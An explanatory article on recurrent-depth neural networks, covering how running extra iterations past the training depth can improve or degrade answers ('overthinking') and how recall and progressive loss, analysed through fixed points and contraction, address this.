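# Overthinking and path independence: what happens when recurrent models run extra iterations

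## What does it mean to run a recurrent model for extra iterations?

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which combines numbers using learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. In most networks, every layer has its own weights, and the designer fixes the number of layers before training. A recurrent model has a group of layers, called the recurrent block, that it applies repeatedly with the same weights. Each pass through the block is an iteration. Because the weights are reused, users can run the trained model for more iterations than it used in training. The extra iterations sometimes let the model solve problems it couldn't solve with fewer, but they can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking.

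"Recurrent" also describes an older kind of network that takes in a sequence one element at a time, so the input's length determines the number of steps. The models discussed here are recurrent in depth, which means they have the whole input from the start and the number of iterations is a separate choice.

### Embedding, block and head

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write such a model as

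f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

Here x is the input, and the embedding p converts it into a vector of internal activations. The recurrent block is r, and r^m means m applications of it, so r^3(z) is r(r(r(z))). The output head h converts the final activations into an answer. The latent state is the vector passed from one iteration to the next. The training depth is the number or range of iterations used in training.

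In the puzzle solvers that Bansal and colleagues started from, p is one convolutional layer (which computes each position of its output from a small neighbourhood of its input), r has four layers and h has three. Running r for ten iterations therefore takes 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers of computation, though the model has weights for only eight layers.

We can raise m after training because the block's output has the same shape as its input, so it can always go back in, and the weights for the next pass already exist. To run an ordinary 44-layer network for one more step, someone would have to add and train a 45th layer. Repeating the last layer is no substitute, because its weights fit the output of the layer before it. Building a very deep ordinary network from the start does not help much either. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained feed-forward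 networks of up to 528 layers on a task with 32-bit strings, and the best of these got 53% of 40-bit strings right. Their much smaller recurrent networks passed 90% on longer strings when run for extra iterations.

A recurrent model can run for more iterations than it did in training, but the extra iterations may not improve its answer. Training adjusts the weights so that the head produces a correct answer from the state after m iterations, but it doesn't directly constrain the state after 2m or 10m. The effect of the extra iterations depends on how the state changes as the block is applied repeatedly.

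### Iteration as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for producing the next state. For a recurrent model the rule is z_{t+1} = r(z_t), starting from z_0 = p(x), and Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, defines looped networks in these terms. (Many models also feed the original input to the block at every iteration, a connection called recall. For any one problem the input stays constant, so the vocabulary below applies unchanged.)

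The state of a real model has thousands of dimensions or more, but two rules on a single number already show the difference that matters most. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, use z → (z+1)/2 and z → z+1:

| Rule | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
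| z → (z+1)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| z → (z+1)/2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.008 |
| z → z+1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| z → z+1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |

The first rule halves the distance to 1 at every iteration, so the starting value and the exact stopping point soon stop mattering. Anil and colleagues call a model path-independent when its result does not depend on the starting value. Under the second rule, the result always depends on both the starting value and exactly when the iterations stop. A model could give the right answer at iteration 10 under either kind of rule, and a training procedure that only checks iteration 10 from one starting state would not distinguish them.

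A *fixed point* is a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, so r(z*) = z*. The first rule has one, at 1, and the second has none. A *limit cycle* is a repeating sequence of states that the system settles into, so that r^k(z) = z for some k greater than 1 but r(z) ≠ z. Starting from 0.5, the rule z → −2z/(1+z²) gives −0.8, 0.976 and −0.9997, then continues to alternate between values ever closer to 1 and −1.

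An *attractor* is a state or set of states towards which nearby states move. For a single fixed point, this means that z_t → z* whenever z_0 is close enough to z*. Limit cycles can also be attractors, as the one above is. Some fixed points are not attractors. Under z → 2z, for example, 0 stays put, but every other starting point moves away from it. A system may have several attractors, in which case the starting state determines which one it reaches.

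The strongest guarantee comes from *contraction*. A rule is a contraction if it brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor,

‖r(a) − r(b)‖ ≤ c‖a − b‖, with c < 1.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and iteration converges to it from any starting point (Banach's fixed-point theorem). The contraction factor c determines the speed of convergence. Cutting the remaining distance a thousandfold takes 10 iterations when c is 0.5 and 688 when c is 0.99, so guaranteed convergence can be of little practical use when c is close to 1. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations a model needs also depends on the difficulty of the input.

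Most models come without such a guarantee, and researchers look instead at what happens close to a fixed point. The tool is the *Jacobian*, J = ∂r/∂z, the matrix of partial derivatives that plays the role of a slope in many dimensions. A small disturbance δ to the state at a fixed point becomes roughly Jδ after one iteration and J^t δ after t of them. Its fate in the long run depends on the *spectral radius*,

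ρ(J) = max |λ_i|,

the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues λ_i of J. If ρ(J) is below 1, small disturbances die out and the fixed point is an attractor. If it is above 1, at least one direction leads away, and Labovich points out that iteration then practically never lands there. At exactly 1, convergence is very slow if it happens at all. For the rule (z+1)/2 the Jacobian is just the number 1/2.

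A spectral radius below 1 is a weaker condition than contraction. It applies only near one fixed point, and it guarantees only that small disturbances shrink eventually. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. The disturbance shrinks towards zero only after further multiplications. Ruling out even temporary growth requires the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how much it can stretch a vector in one step, to stay below 1. Anil and colleagues give this as the condition for contraction when it holds over the whole input domain.

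### Three families of models

The puzzle solvers of Schwarzschild et al. and Bansal et al. are small convolutional networks, usually trained on one task at a time. They train in hours on one to four GPUs, which is why so much of the controlled evidence comes from them. Their convolutions accept inputs of any size, so a network trained on small mazes can run on large ones without modification.

Equilibrium models make the fixed point part of the definition. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from the observation that the states of many networks with shared weights converge as depth grows, and proposed computing the end state directly. The output comes from the state z* that satisfies

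z* = f(x, z*)

where f, in the notation of this literature, is the recurrent block with the input x as one of its arguments. Plain iteration is one way to find z*. Bai and colleagues used a root-finding solver, Broyden's method, which looks for a zero of f(x, z) − z and usually gets there in fewer steps. To train the weights w they differentiated the equation itself, which gives dz*/dw = (I − J)^{-1} ∂f/∂w with J taken at the fixed point. This implicit gradient does not depend on the route the solver took, so the computer need not store the intermediate states, and memory use in their experiments fell by up to 88%.

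Anil and colleagues also use "equilibrium model" for networks that find the fixed point by plain iteration, and we use it that way here. In practice, the search stops after a set number of steps or once the state has nearly stopped changing, so "extra iterations" means allowing more steps or setting a stricter tolerance. A solver can also find a fixed point that is not an attractor, which plain iteration would miss.

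The third family, looped language models, applies the same idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It has eight distinct layers, with two in the prelude (the embedding layers), four in the block and two in the coda (the output layers). Running the block 32 times gives an effective depth of 132 layers. The latent state starts as random noise, and the block receives the prelude's output at every iteration. During training, the number of iterations varied randomly around a mean of 32.

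Designs differ in which layers they repeat. Ouro loops its entire stack of transformer layers, whereas Parcae, like Huginn, loops only a middle portion (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*). The number of extra iterations also varies widely. Ouro was trained with 4 iterations, and *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tests it at 6, while puzzle solvers trained with 30 have run for thousands.

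### Prefix sums and mazes

This research repeatedly uses two tasks because both have an adjustable size and an answer that a conventional program can compute exactly. Extrapolation means using more iterations to solve larger or harder instances than those in training.

In the prefix-sum task the input is a string of bits, and the output at each position is the parity of all the bits so far: 1 if the count of ones up to that point is odd, 0 if it is even. For a six-bit string:

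| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the first input bit to 0 would flip all six output bits, so the last output depends on every input, and information has to travel the length of the string. The convolutions in the basic puzzle solvers cover three neighbouring positions, so one layer moves information one position along and a four-layer block moves it four. Ignoring the few layers outside the loop, it takes at least 8 iterations for the first bit of a 32-bit string to influence the last output, and at least 128 for a 512-bit string, regardless of the weights.

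Part of this limit comes from the network, since a parallel algorithm can compute prefix sums in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the positions they cover, could fit strings using fewer layers than the string has bits. Reach alone is not enough, however, because their 68-layer feed-forward networks had the same reach as the recurrent networks at 16 iterations and still failed on the longer strings. The recurrent networks settled the early bits first and then the later ones, much as a simple program would.

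In the maze task from *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), each maze has exactly one path from start to end. The input is an image with both points marked in colour, and the target marks the pixels on the path. A 9 × 9 maze, the usual training size, is an image of 24 × 24 pixels, and a 59 × 59 maze is 124 × 124 pixels. Larger mazes again need more steps, because whether a corridor belongs to the path depends on where it leads, which may be on the far side of the image. Under the standard scoring, one wrong pixel makes the whole maze wrong. Chess puzzles are a common third task, but their difficulty is based on ratings from human players, which may not reflect how much computation a puzzle requires.

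One maze in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* shows that extra iterations can complete a solution and then damage it. The network had trained on small mazes with six iterations. After four iterations on this maze, its output showed two candidate routes leaving the start. By the seventh, the output showed the complete path, which was still there after the eighth. At the ninth, a few pixels flipped, and the maze no longer counted as solved under strict scoring.

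### Three meanings of "overthinking"

Bansal and colleagues coined the term "overthinking" for the decline that occurs when a recurrent model runs too far beyond its training depth. Here it means a loss of accuracy when a recurrent model runs for more iterations than it needs or was trained for. A low score at a high iteration count does not prove overthinking. As Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, the model may never have computed the answer, so one has to check the earlier iterations too.

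"Overthinking" has a more familiar use for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cut these chains of thought off at successive points and forced an answer each time. It calls the continuation "verbose" if the model already had the right answer and kept it, and "harmful" if the model had the right answer but ended with a wrong one. In tests that combined images and text, harmful continuations affected about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. This resembles the maze result, but the mechanism differs. Each written step adds text for the model to process, while iterating a block adds none. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes the loop as replacing depth, not sequence.

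An earlier use of the term "overthinking" concerns ordinary feed-forward networks. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached extra classifiers to the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks. In up to half of a network's errors, at least one intermediate classifier had the right label. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found something similar in language models prompted with wrongly labelled examples. Switching off every layer after the 16th raised GPT-J's average accuracy across 14 datasets from 37% to 48%. These networks had separate weights for each layer and ran at the same depth as in training, so neither study involved running extra iterations.

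Looped language models blur this last distinction because their output layers can decode the latent state after any iteration. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* applies Kaya and colleagues' term "overthinking" to the loop and examines whether an earlier iteration predicts better than the last. This can happen whether or not the model runs more iterations than it did in training.

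## What goes wrong past the training depth, and what first prevented it?

The puzzle solvers come from a group at the University of Maryland, which called them Deep Thinking networks. Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, brings the group's papers together and starts by comparing networks of equal depth. On image classification and small mazes, a network that repeats one block did about as well as one with separate weights in every layer. In its next papers, the group examined whether sharing weights helped when the networks ran for longer than in training.

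### Small gains from extra iterations

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. At a fixed depth of 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, only slightly more than the 22.5% solved by feed-forward networks. Adding iterations at test time made a larger difference. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes at 20 iterations and more than 70% at 25. Prefix sums followed the same pattern. Recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings with 11 iterations solved only 35% of 40-bit strings when tested with 11 iterations, but more than 90% with extra iterations.

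The third task was chess. The puzzles come from Lichess, an online chess server, and each has a single best next move according to a chess engine. The input is a stack of twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each type of piece in each colour, and the target is an 8 × 8 grid that marks the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. The networks were trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles and tested on harder ones. Every board is the same size, so a harder puzzle, unlike a larger maze, doesn't require information to travel further. Extra iterations helped here too, but only modestly.

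For these results, Schwarzschild and colleagues decoded the state after every iteration and kept the answer with the highest confidence, which they averaged over all pixels for mazes. This rule could still return a right answer that had appeared and then disappeared, so the reported accuracies partly hide any later damage. The rule fails when a later wrong answer has higher confidence than the earlier right one. The researchers ended the paper by asking whether anyone could build a network whose accuracy only rises with more computation, since a person who has solved a maze does not lose the solution when given more time.

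### Accuracy falls while the state keeps moving

A year later, Bansal and colleagues took up that question with wider and deeper baseline networks, which they trained at a depth of 30 iterations and then ran for much longer. On problems slightly harder than those in training, the baselines' accuracy rose at first, peaking at 94.6% on 48-bit strings around iteration 42 and at 85.6% on 13 × 13 mazes around iteration 40. It then fell, and some networks collapsed entirely. On 512-bit strings and 59 × 59 mazes, the baselines scored 0% at every iteration count, which is a failure to extrapolate rather than overthinking.

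The difficulty of the test problems doesn't explain the decline. Bansal and colleagues also ran networks trained on 32-bit strings on easier, 24-bit ones. The networks solved these in fewer than 30 iterations, but those without the changes described below lost the correct answers when run for more iterations. Testing only at the training depth doesn't reveal this problem. At 30 iterations, the baselines solved 100% of new 32-bit strings and new 9 × 9 mazes, as did the networks that remained stable when run longer.

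To see what the state was doing, Bansal and colleagues measured how far it moved in each iteration,

Δ_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖,

where z_t is the latent state after iteration t. A state that approaches a fixed point makes Δ_t shrink towards zero. On 13 × 13 mazes, Δ_t shrank for the networks with both of their remedies and exploded for the networks without recall.

It is tempting to conclude that the answers went wrong because the numbers became too large, but this can't be the whole explanation. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, point out that these networks have no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output). The layers consist of convolutions, additions and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying the state by a positive number c multiplies everything downstream by c:

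r(cz) = c·r(z) and h(cz) = c·h(z).

The head produces two scores for each pixel, "on the path" and "off the path", and the larger one determines the label. If the whole state grows tenfold, both scores grow tenfold and the label stays the same. So growth alone could not have changed a baseline's answer, short of numerical overflow. The relative sizes of the activations must also have changed, altering whatever information about the puzzle was still in the state.

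### Recall

In the baseline, the input enters only once, through the embedding. After that, everything the network has to go on is in the latent state. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that training is noisy and leaves the block imperfect, so that each pass may lose or distort a little information, and that thousands of passes could add up to a serious loss. Their remedy was to give the block the original input at every iteration:

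z_{t+1} = r([z_t, x]).

The square brackets mean concatenation. In the maze network, the state has 128 channels (numbers per pixel) and the image has three (red, green and blue), so concatenating them gives 131. One added convolutional layer reduces these to 128, and the usual four layers follow. An iteration with recall therefore has five layers instead of four.

With recall, the network always has access to the puzzle. If it loses its partial solution, it still has the information it needs to rebuild it at the next iteration. The added layer also brings some extra weights, but Bansal and colleagues argue that the improvement is far larger than extra width or depth would give. Transformers can have the same problem without recall. Labovich later proved that looped networks without recall can depend on their input only very weakly, and also found that small looped transformers without it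 scored 0% on 512-bit prefix sums in every configuration.

Even with access to the input, a network could still learn a routine that takes exactly 30 iterations and produces nonsense afterwards, because standard training only evaluates the answer at iteration 30.

### Progressive loss

The other remedy changes the training procedure. Bansal and colleagues wanted each iteration to improve on whatever partial solution it receives, regardless of how many iterations came before. For each batch of training problems, with m as the maximum number of iterations (30 in the main experiments), the algorithm does the following:

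1. Draw a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and then a random number k between 1 and m − n.
2. Run the block n times without recording the information needed to compute gradients. The result is a partial solution, z_n.
3. Treat z_n as a starting state, run the block k more times, and decode an answer. The error of this answer is the progressive loss, L_prog.
4. Start again from the embedding, run all m iterations, and decode an answer. Its error is the ordinary loss, L_max.
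5. Adjust the weights to reduce the weighted sum L = (1 − α)·L_max + α·L_prog.

Suppose that n is 12 and k is 7. The network has to have the right answer after 19 iterations, but the gradient passes back through only the last seven. Training can therefore improve the result only by making the block better at continuing from the state that the first twelve iterations produced. On the next batch, n might be 3 and k might be 20. Since the starting point and the final iteration are both unpredictable, a behaviour that works only at, say, the fifth iteration brings no reliable benefit. With m = 30, the network runs for about 23 iterations on average, and the gradient passes through about eight of them.

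The sum n + k never exceeds m, so training includes no states from beyond iteration 30, and running the network to iteration 1,000 is still extrapolation. The hope is that a block that can continue from many different partial solutions will also work on later states.

The weight α sets the balance between the two losses, from only the ordinary loss at α = 0 to only the progressive loss at α = 1. Bansal and colleagues tried a handful of values for each task and settled on 1 for prefix sums, 0.01 for mazes and 0.5 for chess. They offer no rule for predicting the best value, and it differs by a factor of 100 between prefix sums and mazes, which are fairly similar puzzles, so each new task requires a search.

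### What each remedy contributed

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with neither remedy, with one, and with both. The table gives peak accuracy in per cent, with the iteration of the peak in parentheses. The feed-forward networks were as deep as a 30-iteration baseline.

| Network | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 27.2 | 0 | 38.2 | 0 | 61.2 |
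| Baseline | 94.6 (42) | 0 | 85.6 (40) | 0 | 78.8 (32) |
| Progressive loss only | 97.7 (27) | 11.3 (171) | 86.1 (38) | 0 | 82.3 (43) |
| Recall only | 99.97 (46) | 96.2 (466) | 99.9 (94) | 82.7 (999) | 82.1 (29) |
| Both | 99.96 (26) | 97.1 (237) | 99.9 (70) | 97.3 (984) | 82.7 (57) |

Recall accounts for most of the extrapolation. Without it, no network solved any 59 × 59 maze, and the best result on 512-bit strings was 11.3%. Recall also prevented overthinking on the 48-bit strings and the 13 × 13 mazes, where the networks trained with progressive loss alone still declined after their peak.

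On prefix sums, networks with recall reached nearly the same accuracy with or without progressive loss, but those trained with the ordinary loss needed about twice as many iterations. On the large mazes, progressive loss raised average accuracy from about 83% to 97% and cut the margin of error from 15 percentage points to less than one. The wide margin without it means that training with recall alone sometimes produced a good maze solver and sometimes a much worse one.

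One ablation removes the random starting point by fixing n at 0, so the deadline still varies but the network always starts from the embedding. Networks with recall trained this way solved 90.27% (± 5.95 points) of 512-bit strings, against 97.12% (± 1.88 points) with random n. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the random start helps, but the evidence is thin because the margins of error overlap. Varying the deadline alone seems to have brought no benefit on this task, since networks with recall solved 96.2% with no progressive loss at all.

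They also tried a loss that penalizes slow solutions by giving later iterations more weight. Networks trained with it scored 72.45% on 512-bit strings. On mazes, their training accuracy was above 99%, and they solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none at 59 × 59.

Chess was the one task where recall alone did not prevent overthinking. The peak accuracies in the table differ by only about four points between the baseline and the full method, but peaks don't show how accuracy changes in later iterations. Only the networks with both remedies kept their accuracy, while the others declined seriously after about 70 iterations.

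In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) repeated the chess comparison with recall networks and saw accuracy collapse more abruptly. Without progressive loss, accuracy peaked at 80.8% at iteration 30, then fell to 0.6% by iteration 40 and was 0.9% at iteration 50. With progressive loss, it was still 83.5% at iteration 50. They also followed 512 puzzles through the run without progressive loss. The network had the right move at some iteration for 84.8% of them, but for none at the last iteration. It isn't clear why the collapse came so much earlier than in the original experiments.

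These networks received the board at every iteration, so a missing input cannot explain the result. Without progressive loss, the recall networks of Bansal and colleagues did best on chess at iteration 29, almost exactly the training depth. With progressive loss, accuracy peaked at iteration 57 and then held. The timing of these peaks fits the idea that ordinary training had produced a routine tied to a particular number of iterations.

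### How far the full method reached

With both remedies in place, Bansal and colleagues tested the maze networks up to the limits of their hardware. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 30 iterations solved 74 out of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201 when run for 2,000 iterations, which amounts to 10,004 layers. Strict scoring understates this result, because each maze is an image of 408 × 408 pixels, or 166,464 in total, and a single wrong pixel counted as a failure. Of the 26 failures, 20 had only one wrong pixel and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801 × 801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations.

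Because accuracy rose and then stayed level, one could choose a large number of iterations in advance, without a stopping rule or the earlier paper's maximum-confidence rule. Bansal and colleagues kept the maximum-confidence rule for the baselines in their extrapolation tests and reported that it helped only marginally.

### Disturbing the network during a run

Because Δ_t shrank, Bansal and colleagues suspected that their networks were converging to a fixed point at the solution. If so, a network should return to the solution after a disturbance. They tested this by disturbing the state or the input partway through the iterations.

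The first set of tests used 13 × 13 mazes. One test added random noise, with mean zero and standard deviation one, to every activation after the first iteration. Another replaced the state at the first iteration with zeros. In the third, the network worked on maze B for 50 iterations, then received maze A as input while keeping its state from maze B. The table gives the peak accuracy and the average number of iterations to a solution, counted in the third test from the switch to maze A.

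| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Swapped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.7 (87%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive loss only | 16.9 (95%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Both | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Four of the zeros in this table follow from the networks' design, and no training could have avoided them. A network without recall cannot solve maze A from a state that contains only maze B. It also cannot recover from a blank state, because a block without bias terms always returns zeros when applied to zeros. Noise is the fairer test, since some trace of the maze might have survived underneath it. The networks without recall failed that test too, including those trained with progressive loss, which was meant to teach them to continue from imperfect states.

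When started from zeros instead of the usual embedding, the recall-only networks needed about twelve more iterations, and their accuracy on the mazes fell by a few percentage points. The networks with both recall and progressive loss needed less than half an iteration more. These networks depended little on the particular starting state they had always had in training, which is what a random starting point was meant to achieve.

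The network took longer to recover from the swap, which gave it a finished solution to the wrong maze, than from the blank state (28.8 iterations against 22.5). The old path has to disappear while the new one forms, so the network does not simply discard its state and start over when the input changes. It still ended with the solution to maze A in every case. Anil and colleagues later based their general measure of path independence on the same idea of starting one problem from another problem's end state.

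Bansal and colleagues also set the features to zero after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze. This erased the solution and everything the embedding had supplied, but the recall networks solved the maze again from the input alone. The answer therefore did not persist only because the block had learned to leave a finished state unchanged.

The remaining tests changed the input and left the state alone. A network without recall can't respond to this, since it never receives the input again. For prefix sums, Bansal and colleagues let the network solve a 48-bit string, flipped one input bit after 50 iterations, and counted the iterations until the output was right again. The recovery time fell linearly with the position of the flipped bit, as one would expect if the correction moves along the string at a steady pace. Flipping bit 10 reverses the last 39 output bits, whereas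 flipping bit 40 reverses only the last nine. In the maze test, they moved the end of the path two steps closer to the start. The networks with recall corrected the path in very few iterations, so they kept the part of the old solution that still applied.

In all of these tests, the final answer depended on the current input and hardly at all on the state's earlier contents. This is good evidence that the networks recover from disturbances on small mazes and short strings, which they solved almost perfectly when undisturbed. It doesn't show that they would recover equally well on a 59 × 59 maze, where a disturbance has much further to spread.

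Returning to the right answer is also weaker evidence for a fixed point than Bansal and colleagues took it to be, because a network can do so without its state coming to rest. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) later found in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that the state of this maze solver usually ends up alternating between two points. A shrinking change in state per iteration doesn't show that the network has solved a maze either, since the change shrank in the same way when Bansal and colleagues fed the maze networks random noise.

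### Where the remedies fell short

The published averages include only networks that trained successfully, so they don't measure how often a new training run would succeed. Bansal and colleagues left out every network whose training accuracy stayed below 99%. This removed about half of the chess networks, one in five of the maze networks with recall, and 6 of the 20 prefix-sum networks that had progressive loss without recall. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing methods, because testing a network that hasn't learned the small problems reveals little about large ones.

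Later replications were less consistent. In tests by Tran and colleagues on 31 × 31 mazes, recall networks without progressive loss averaged 73.9% accuracy, with one run solving nearly every maze and another levelling off at 47.9%. Adding progressive loss narrowed the spread between runs but raised the average only to 75.0%, far below the 97% that Bansal and colleagues had reported for much larger mazes. Overthinking accounts for only a small part of these failures, since average accuracy at iteration 300 was almost identical to the peak. Tran and colleagues also followed 128 mazes individually. Recall without progressive loss gave the right path at some iteration for 51.6% of them and at the last iteration for 43.8%, so it lost some solutions but never found the right path for almost half of the mazes.

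Success depended heavily on width. The prefix-sum networks of Bansal and colleagues had 400 channels. Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks with only 32 channels, using both recall and progressive loss, and just two of them passed 90% on 512-bit strings. To find out why, they computed the spectral norm of the weights in each of the block's four convolutional layers, which measures the most that the layer can stretch a vector. The norm was typically above 1, so the block could enlarge the state at every iteration. Growth that is harmless over 30 iterations can cause an overflow over several hundred. In the few successful runs, the state could shrink from one iteration to the next even though the weights allowed it to grow. Neither recall nor progressive loss enforces this, so it depends on the training run.

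Growth is also more harmful in a network with recall than in the baseline, because the input x stays the same size while the state grows. Once the state is a thousand times larger, the recalled input is only a tiny part of what the block receives, so the connection meant to keep the puzzle available has almost no effect.

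## Why does the network need to see its input at every step?

Bansal and colleagues explained informally that each pass loses a little information about the puzzle and recall puts it back. That doesn't explain why training can't teach the block to keep the information, or why some networks with recall still fail. We can see most of what goes wrong by considering a state that is a single number.

### A state of one number

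Suppose each iteration computes

z_{t+1} = a·z_t + b·x

where z is the state, x is the input, and a and b are fixed weights. The state starts at z_0 = x. Without recall, b is 0, and the state after t iterations is a^t·x. The table shows a^t, which is also the factor by which t iterations multiply an error in the starting state.

| a | t = 30 | t = 100 | t = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.00003 | 0.00000000000002 |
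| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 4.3 | 132 | 2.3 million |

With a = 0.9, about 4% of the input remains after 30 iterations and almost nothing after 100. In exact arithmetic, the output head could scale the remainder back up, but a trained network's iterations are not exact. If x is 1 and each iteration adds an error of 0.001, the errors build up to about 0.01 and exceed what is left of the input from iteration 44 onwards.

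With a = 1, the input keeps its full size, but so does every error. Errors of 0.001 per iteration add up to the size of the input after 1,000 iterations.

With a = 1.05, an early error is about four times as large after 30 iterations and 2 million times as large after 300. The input grows just as fast here, so the ratio of error to input hardly changes. But a real state has many directions, each with its own factor. If the answer lies along a direction with factor 1 and an error along a direction with factor 1.05, the error grows 2 million times larger relative to the answer in 300 iterations. This uneven growth would explain how the baselines lost their answers, since growth by one common factor could not have changed those answers.

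Recall changes the outcome if |a| is below 1. The state is then

z_t = a^t·z_0 + b·x·(1 − a^t)/(1 − a),

which approaches b·x/(1 − a). The limit depends on the input and not on the starting state, whose contribution a^t·z_0 dies out. (The earlier rule z → (z+1)/2 is the case a = b = 0.5 with x = 1.) With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and x = 1, the limit is 1. An error of 0.001 per iteration still builds up to 0.01, but the input's contribution now stays at 1. The same shrinkage that wiped out the input without recall now wipes out old errors.

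Recall does not help if a is 1 or more. With a = 1, every iteration adds another b·x, and the state grows without limit. Some looped language models add the input to a state that keeps its full weight (a = 1). Prairie, Novack and colleagues point out in *Parcae* (2026) that this puts the linear part of the update at the edge of stability.

### Without recall, a choice among preset answers

Labovich extends this reasoning from one number to looped networks in general. The criterion for success is that the network reaches a correct fixed point, on the grounds that only there can one run it for any number of further iterations without losing the answer. This requires three properties:

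- *Local attraction*: the fixed point is an attractor. Otherwise rounding errors alone would push the state away.
- *Input-dependence*: the fixed point varies with the input in a useful way. The rule z → z/2 converges perfectly, but it converges to 0 for every puzzle.
- *Geometry*: the weights that give the other two properties fill a broad region, not a thin sliver that training could easily miss.

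A network without recall fails on input-dependence. Its fixed points are the solutions of r(z) − z = 0, where r is the recurrent block. The Jacobian of r(z) − z is J − I, where J is the Jacobian of r. This matrix is invertible unless J has an eigenvalue of 1, and Labovich proves that for almost all weights, J has no such eigenvalue at any fixed point. When J − I is invertible at a fixed point, no other point close enough to it solves the equation, so the fixed point is isolated. A network can have at most countably many isolated fixed points, and only finitely many if the state stays bounded.

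In the one-number example, the exception to "almost all" is a = 1. Every number is then a fixed point, so the state can hold any input. If a is 0.9999 or 1.0001 instead, 0 is the only fixed point.

The input can't change where the fixed points are, so it can only determine which one the state reaches. For example, the rule z → tanh(2z), where tanh is a smooth function with values between −1 and 1, has attractors at about 0.958 and −0.958. Any positive input, such as 0.1 or 3, leads to 0.958, and any negative input leads to −0.958, so the end state retains only the sign of the input.

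The proof assumes that varying the state and the weights together can move r(z) − z in every direction. A linear layer satisfies this easily, since a bias term alone can do it, but Labovich does not prove it for transformers. The proof also assumes a smooth network, so it doesn't strictly cover the puzzle solvers, whose layers set negative numbers to zero and therefore have a kink there.

A finite set of preset answers could still be large enough. 32-bit strings have about 4 billion possible prefix-sum outputs, and the proof doesn't rule out a network with a fixed point for each. The network would also need to divide up the starting states so that every puzzle leads to its own answer. Labovich argues that training is unlikely to find such an arrangement, because the derivative of the end state with respect to the input vanishes. By the chain rule, this derivative is a product of one Jacobian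 per iteration. Near an attracting fixed point, every factor is close to J, so the product shrinks roughly like ρ(J)^t, just as a^t did above, and so does the training signal for how the end state should depend on the input.

A spectral radius above 1 avoids the vanishing gradient, but then the state practically never reaches the fixed point. With a radius just below 1, convergence is slow, and the gradient of the fixed point with respect to the weights can explode because it contains (I − J)^{-1}. In one dimension this factor is 1/(1 − a), which is 10 for a = 0.9 and 1,000 for a = 0.999.

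These results describe the long run. With a spectral radius of 0.9, 4% of the gradient remains after 30 iterations, and a network doesn't have to be near a fixed point by then. The baselines of Bansal and colleagues had no recall and solved every new 32-bit string at iteration 30. They avoided the theory's dilemma during training by computing the answer while their state was still changing, and extra iterations then destroyed the answer. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports the same pattern for small transformers trained on linear regression, where test error without recall rose soon after the number of iterations used in training.

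### With recall, an end state that varies with the input

With recall, the fixed point satisfies z* = f(z*, x), where f is the block with the input as its second argument. Changing x slightly changes the equation itself, so the solution moves. To find out how far, differentiate both sides with respect to x:

dz*/dx = J·dz*/dx + B, and therefore dz*/dx = (I − J)^{-1}·B.

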